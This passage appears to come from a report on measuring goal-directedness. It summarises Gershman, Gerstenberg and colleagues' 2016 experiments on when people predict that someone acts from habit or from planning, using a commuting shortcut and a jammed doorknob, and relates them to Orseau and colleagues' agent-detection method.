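People often judge whether others have goals, and Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their method's results with those judgements. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) studied when people expect others to act from habit. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest route between work and home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, as a planner would, compared with 86 per cent of those who had seen eight.

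Repetition made people a little more willing to expect a habit, but they still overwhelmingly expected a plan. They may have overestimated how much others plan. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which most people, after nine repetitions, missed half of the shortcuts that later became available.

People also took habit into account only when prompted. When researchers told 51 people that a commuter might form a habit, the people's estimates of the chance that he would stick to his old route rose with the number of days he had taken it, levelling off at around 50 per cent. When 33 others were asked the same question without any mention of habits, the number of days made no significant difference to their estimates.

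People were much more inclined to expect habits in a story about a doorknob. A man starts a new job and learns that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if anticlockwise, although he knew about the fault in both cases. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may associate navigation with planning and doorknobs with routine, which in Bayesian terms would mean that the prior depends on the type of task.

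Participants also used clues about how the man reached his decision. If his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 when he acted at once and 64 when he hesitated first. They were more likely to expect the mistake when he was preoccupied with a meeting than when his mind was clear. When the door did jam and trapped a colleague, they blamed him less if he had the habit (48 out of 100, compared with 69 if he didn't).

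Orseau and colleagues' method and MEG use only which actions the demonstrator takes, not how long it takes to choose them. An observer who also recorded these times could test whether hesitation predicts a departure from routine, which a table of past actions would not show.
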